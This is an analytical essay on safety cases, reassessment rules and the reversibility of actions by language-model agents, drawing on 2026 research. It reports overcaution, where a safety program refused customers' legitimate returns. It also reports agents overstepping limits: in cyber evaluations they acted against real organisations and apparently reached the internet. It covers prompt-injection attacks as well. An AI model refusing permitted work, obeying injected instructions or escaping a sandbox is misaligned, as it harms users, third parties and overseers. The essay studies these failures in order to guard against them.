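A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Under UL 4600, a voluntary US standard for autonomous products, operators keep updating the safety case as they learn from running the system. They attach *safety performance indicators* to its claims. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and crossing the threshold means the claim may no longer be true.

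For example, a safety case might claim that a car recognises standing water in time to stop. The indicator could be the number of late braking events per 1,000 wet miles. If that number rises above the threshold, engineers have to re-examine the claim, even if nobody has been hurt. This applies whether the cause is a dirty sensor, new software or a blocked drain.

Counting only fatal crashes would reveal a problem too late, so operators also count near misses and other early signs. Bishop and colleagues say the main difficulty is working out how these signs relate to actual accidents. A fleet may brake late more often because it has become less safe, or because the operator has started sending it out in heavier rain.

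### Which changes require a new assessment

Regulators, like assessors, have to judge what old evidence is worth after a change, and most of their rules are clearer about changes to the product than about changes to the conditions in which it is used.

| Rule | Changes to the product that call for a new assessment | Does a change in the world count? |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Any that could undermine a claim in the safety case | Yes, if it undermines a claim |
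| UN regulation on automated driving | Modifications that the approval authority decides need further checks | Manufacturers must monitor and report its effects, but it does not automatically require a new approval |
| EU AI Act | Unplanned changes that affect compliance, and changes of intended purpose | Not by itself |
| US rules for medical devices | Changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless an approved plan covers them | Not by itself |

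The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted its rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. They must also run an audited safety management system throughout the product's life and keep monitoring the product's performance on the road (UN News, 2026). As with other UN vehicle regulations, they must notify the approval authority when they modify an approved type.

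The rules on updates are still developing. In May 2026, negotiators had set aside "system updates and thresholds", among other topics, for further work, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. The site also reports that on 2 October the European Commission proposed amendments that include an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures. Such a plan would suit a blackout or a faulty update better than rules written for one defective car.

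Under the EU AI Act, a *substantial modification* is a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. Once the Act's high-risk duties apply, such a change will require a new conformity assessment, the formal check that a system meets those requirements. If a system keeps learning in service, changes that the provider specified beforehand do not count as substantial modifications.

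The Act defines intended purpose to include the context and conditions of use, so a provider that offers an assessed system for a different setting may need a new assessment. Gradual change within the original setting does not require one, although the provider must monitor the system and correct it if it stops complying. The Act mostly leaves cars to separate vehicle-approval law, so these reassessment rules matter more for other high-risk systems.

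The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some future changes to a medical device when it approves the device. In a *predetermined change control plan*, the manufacturer describes the modifications it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. In 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve these plans, and the agency issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. For example, a company could plan to retrain a program that reads scans whenever hospitals adopt a new type of scanner. If the company follows the approved plan, it does not need a new submission for each retraining.

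Without such a plan, rules that apply only when the product changes can discourage repairs. A company may need a fresh review if it retrains its program to suit the new scanner, but not if it leaves the old program in place, even if that program's accuracy has fallen. Monitoring duties reduce this problem only if the company measures accuracy separately on the new scanners and acts on the result.

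The operator of a driverless fleet can go further and write expiry conditions into its safety case. For instance, its evidence about braking could expire in any month when more than 1% of the fleet's miles are on icy roads. The cars would then avoid icy roads until engineers had reviewed the evidence, even if no software had changed and no indicator had crossed its threshold.

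## Software agents that act on live systems

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses a *tool call*, such as editing a file, sending an email or buying a ticket, reads the result and then chooses the next one. As with a self-driving car, its surroundings change and some of its mistakes are permanent, but it can undo more of its actions than a car can. A designer can therefore let it act alone when a mistake is easy to reverse and make it ask a person when it isn't. This requires knowing which actions can be reversed, and for how long.

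### Rolling back the context but not the world

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides an agent's state into its context, which is the text the model has read and written so far, and the state of the world. The context is only data, so software can delete the last twenty steps and the model will carry on as if they had never happened. But deleting a step from the context does not reverse what the agent did in the world, such as paying an invoice.

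Rolling back only the context can cause a second mistake. Suppose an agent pays a £400 invoice and then crashes, and the operator restores it from a copy saved before the payment. The restored context has no record of the payment, so the agent may pay again. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) points to a method called ACRFence, which records irreversible effects and uses that record to restrict what a restored agent may retry.

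Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes. Some change nothing, some have an exact inverse, some have only an acceptable repair (such as cancelling a ticket for a fee), and some have no repair. They call the first class "idempotent", which is confusing because the word normally describes any action that has the same effect whether done once or twice. Deleting a file is idempotent in that sense, even though it changes the system.

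An agent can use the classes to handle a user who changes her mind halfway through a task. It finds the earliest action that both conflicts with the new request and cannot be exactly reversed. It then returns to the point just before that action, repairs what it can and plans again from there. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, this method worked about as well as starting over and discarded 14.6 times fewer completed steps. But it also undoes later actions that were still fine. If the user moves her hotel from Friday to Saturday, the agent cancels a suitable train ticket because it bought the ticket after booking the hotel.

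### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi use a similar scale with five classes. The examples here are illustrations.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Reading a file | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved state | Editing a private file after copying it | Act, then tell the user |
| R2, compensable | A further step at a known, limited cost | Booking a ticket with a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
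| R3, hard to recover | Another person's help or open-ended effort | Removing a colleague's access | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Impossible | Publishing a customer's address | Never act alone |

An action belongs in R1 only if someone has recorded the earlier state in full, the agent can restore it without anyone's help, and nobody outside has seen the change or acted on it. A log of every edit may satisfy only the first of these conditions.

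The two scales classify email differently. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery to outsiders in R4, even if the agent can delete the stored message. The right class depends on what the email contains, because a correction is enough to fix a wrong meeting time but not a leaked medical record.

A budget for R2 actions, like a limit on collisions, has to cover the whole run, because a hundred purchases of £50 add up to £5,000.

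### Testing the classes on recorded attacks

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. They put 62% in R0 and 21.5% in R4. Among the tools that change anything, 57% were in R4. These figures don't measure how often agents use each tool.

The labels are drafts that the researchers wrote with AI assistance. One of the two researchers reviewed a sample of 150, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed in batches. He rated 148 tools, giving 75 the same class as in the registry, 67 a less reversible one and 6 a more reversible one. Waghmare and Sufi say this is not a measure of accuracy, since no independent second reviewer took part. Still, nearly all the disagreements are in the same direction, which suggests that the registry may overstate how reversible the tools are.

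They then took 2,158 recorded runs of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and worked out where different rules would have made the agent pause to ask a person. In 949 of the runs, the agent met a *prompt injection*, an instruction that an attacker hides in something the agent reads. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and in 29 of those the researchers could tie it to a particular action.

| Rule | Attack actions stopped for approval, out of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
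|---|---|---|
| Ask before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before any action that writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility classes, taking earlier steps into account | 29 | 1,904 |

The third rule stopped 11 more actions than the simple rule only because it treats fetching a web page as a possible leak. An agent can give away private data in the address it requests. When the researchers counted fetching as ordinary reading, the third rule stopped 18 actions, the same number as the simple rule. A designer could get much of the benefit by adding web requests to the simple rule, without classifying 536 tools.

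The score of 29 out of 29 also comes from a small sample. By the rule of three, it would be compatible with missing about 10% of such actions even if the 29 had been chosen at random. They were not, because the researchers had to leave out 18 successful attacks.

The classes added nine approval requests in harmless runs, although the researchers had hypothesised a reduction. At about 1.6 requests per run, a company with 1,000 runs a day would have to answer about 1,600 requests a day, which would take about 13 hours at 30 seconds each. Someone who approves that many may stop reading them. The study only replayed old runs, so it cannot show whether that happens or what an agent would try after a refusal.

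### Searching for a way back

Another approach is to look for a way to undo each action before taking it. In *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a person writes down which tools reverse which others, under what conditions and at what loss. When the agent proposes a call, the program searches for a sequence of steps that would reverse it and gives the sequence the score of its lowest-scoring step, from 0 to 1. It refuses the call if the score is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete sequence.

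Such a search can account for the current state. If an airline allows free cancellation for 24 hours, a booking made on Monday can be reversed for free that day but not on Wednesday. A fixed "reversible" or "irreversible" label on the booking tool would not reflect this change unless someone had written a rule for it.

Kang and colleagues tested six models as customer-service agents for a simulated airline, shop and phone company. Average task scores rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. Four of the six airline agents gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, but one shop agent's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. In the shop, the program often refused to process returns and exchanges, which customers may legitimately have wanted.

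It is also unclear whether searching for ways to undo changes helped. In a separate airline test, Kang and colleagues removed nearly all the undo paths, so the program refused almost every change to a booking. Its score rose by 0.087, about the same as the 0.080 gain for the full version. The researchers never carried out the undo sequences, so nobody knows how many would have worked.

Waghmare and Sufi did not compare their classes with this method. Both approaches rely on records that people have to write and keep correct, and both assess an action before it happens, when what other people will do afterwards is still unknown.

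### When other people keep working

An undo that works on an idle system can destroy work that someone else has done since the agent's change. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent's tool edit a file, sometimes added a later edit by another person, and then tried three ways of undoing the agent's change. Each result was the same for all four test files.

| Later edit | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if nothing else has changed | Merge the versions |
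|---|---|---|---|
| None | Undoes the agent's edit | Undoes the agent's edit | Undoes the agent's edit |
| In another paragraph | Erases the later work | Leaves the file alone | Undoes the agent's edit and keeps the later work |
| On the same line | Erases the later work | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

The database tests show why this damage can be hard to notice. The agent created a table, another user added a row to it, and the undo deleted the whole table. The database then matched its original state, so a before-and-after comparison would have reported a perfect recovery even though the other user's row was gone.

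Git records successive versions of a project, and its standard undo removes the latest one. A colleague had saved a newer version after the agent's mistake, so the undo removed the colleague's version from the project's main line and left the mistake in place.

A safer undo first checks that the agent's change is still there. If an agent wrongly raises a price from £20 to £200 and a colleague then sets it to £25, the instruction "change it back to £20 if it is still £200" does nothing, so the colleague's price survives. In the tests, these conditional updates protected every later change to the same row. But the tests made all changes one at a time, so they do not show what happens if a colleague saves an edit between the check and the undo.

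Even a successful merge can leave errors. If a colleague has used the incorrect £200 price to calculate a total in another paragraph, the merge corrects the price but leaves the total wrong.

The chance of cleanly undoing an agent's change falls with time, because other people may change the same record. If colleagues change a record once every two hours on average, at random times, the chance that nobody has changed it again is 92% after ten minutes and 2% after eight hours. An agent that reports each change as it makes it gives people a much better chance of reversing its mistakes than one that sends a summary at the end of the day.

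### Websites that change

In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) measured how much redesigning a website affects an agent's performance. They built an encyclopaedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions based on different eras of web design, and kept the tasks and contents the same across versions. The table gives the success rates of a small model, Qwen-3 4B.

| Training | Version 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
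|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None on these sites | 22.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% | 20.7% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| Version 1 only | 23.0% | 19.1% | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 31.3% | 31.0% | 29.7% |

Training an agent on version 1 hardly helped on that version and halved the success rate on version 5. An agent trained on five versions did almost as well on the sixth, which was not in its training data. That agent also had more training examples, so the variety of versions may not explain the whole gain.

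The form of the input also mattered. One model that handles both text and images succeeded on 20% to 28% of tasks when it read the page's code and on 3% to 21% when it used labelled screenshots, depending on the version of the site. People succeeded on about 97%. The models tested were small, and the versions differ by more than most websites change in a year, so a stronger agent would probably lose less from an ordinary redesign.

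A site redesign can also change what an agent can undo. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web forms, closed the tab and reopened it. Chromium and Firefox restored text in plain boxes, but Safari lost it unless the page had saved it. All three browsers lost text in boxes that allow formatting. If a site switches from plain boxes to formatted ones, closing a tab can start to destroy drafts even though the agent and its tools are the same.

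### Why a benchmark score ages

A benchmark that uses live websites goes out of date as those sites change. *WebForge* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 12% of a sample of web tasks expired within a year. If an agent solves 80% of the tasks in a new benchmark and 12% of the tasks become impossible over the next year, the same agent will then score about 70%. A newer agent that scores 75% that year looks worse than the first agent did with its original 80%, but it solves about 85% of the tasks that are still possible.

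Researchers repair old benchmarks in different ways, which makes scores hard to compare. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) describes how one company dropped 55 of the WebVoyager benchmark's 643 tasks as "impossible", though many were only difficult, and how another rewrote numerous tasks in ways that made them easier. An agent that solves 500 of the 643 tasks scores 78%, but if it failed all 55 of the dropped tasks, removing them raises its score to 85%.

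*Back to Basics* (2026) follows a better rule. It removes a task only because of its wording or website, never because of how an agent did on it. The paper drops nine websites from one benchmark because they blocked the researchers' network, and warns that its scores are not comparable with those on the full set. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) commits its developers to regularly checking the live pages behind their tasks and archiving each old version of the benchmark.

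Rankings of agents may stay accurate longer than their scores. *EverydayBench* (2026) reran three agents after 30 days and found the same order by average score, although about 13% of the comparisons on individual tasks had changed. It also rescores saved answers 20 and 30 days later, which separates changes in the web from changes in the agent because the answers stay the same.

Changes in tools and models are at least as important, but comparable measurements are hard to find. For instance, a file service might stop keeping deleted files for 30 days, which would make deletion irreversible even though the tool's name stayed the same. Waghmare and Sufi warn that their records can go stale in this way. Their replay can also go stale, because a newer model might respond to the same attacks with different actions. An operator can record the version of the model and every tool with each test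 result, and rerun a fixed set of tasks whenever a version changes. To catch model updates that a supplier doesn't announce, the operator can also run the same tasks daily and feed the results to a change detector.

### Sandboxes and live tests

A *sandbox* is an isolated copy of a system that testers can reset. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) classified 40 agent safety benchmarks. Of these, 34 were sandboxed and four were more realistic setups that run real tools in isolated containers. One used a language model to imitate the tools, and only one used live systems.

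Agents can do worse outside a sandbox. *WebChoreArena* (2025) compared three models on simulated and real websites, using tedious tasks such as collecting figures from many pages.

| Model | Simulated sites | Real sites |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 31.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.8% | 24.3% |
| GPT-4o | 3.4% | 5.7% |

The 70 real-site tasks were a separate set, so they may have been harder, and many real sites blocked the agents. The models ranked in the same order in both tests, which suggests that a sandbox is more useful for choosing between agents than for predicting how often one will succeed.

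The effect of sandboxes on measured safety is less clear. Li and colleagues report more unsafe behaviour on more realistic benchmarks. In one that ran real tools in containers, agents behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of the tasks where unsafe behaviour could occur, while in a benchmark with imitated tools they failed in 24% of cases. But the two benchmarks used different tasks and definitions, so realism may not be the cause of the difference.

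Results can also differ widely within the same benchmark. In Li and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, injected instructions succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in essentially every case. In the older AgentDojo runs used in Waghmare and Sufi's study, the attacks succeeded against Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 5% of the time. A gap this large between two models from the same company may largely reflect differences in how the researchers ran the tests, so neither figure is a safe estimate for a deployed agent.

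Resetting the sandbox between tasks also hides how damage could build up. If an agent deletes a file in one task, the file is back for the next. Li and colleagues found no benchmark that systematically measures how safety changes over long use.

Practices that are harmless in testing can cause problems on live systems. *Fara-7B* (2025) handles dropped connections by restarting the task in a fresh browser with no memory of the earlier attempt. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but an agent that did this while shopping could place the same order twice.

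Live tests avoid some of these problems but can harm people who never agreed to take part. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. According to its technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), the attempts failed and caused no known harm. That month, Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations after finding signs that its models had reached the internet during tests, and notified three affected organisations.

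A tester therefore has to check a sandbox's isolation before relying on it, for example by confirming from inside that no outside address responds. She can then give the agent access to the live system in stages that follow the reversibility classes. The agent could start by only reading, then edit backed-up files that nobody else is using, and then make purchases within a small total budget.

When an action is irreversible, such as sending an email or a payment order, the agent can draft it and leave it unsent while a person judges whether it was right. This tests the agent's decisions on real cases without the risk of carrying them out, but it does not show how customers would have replied or what the agent would have done next.
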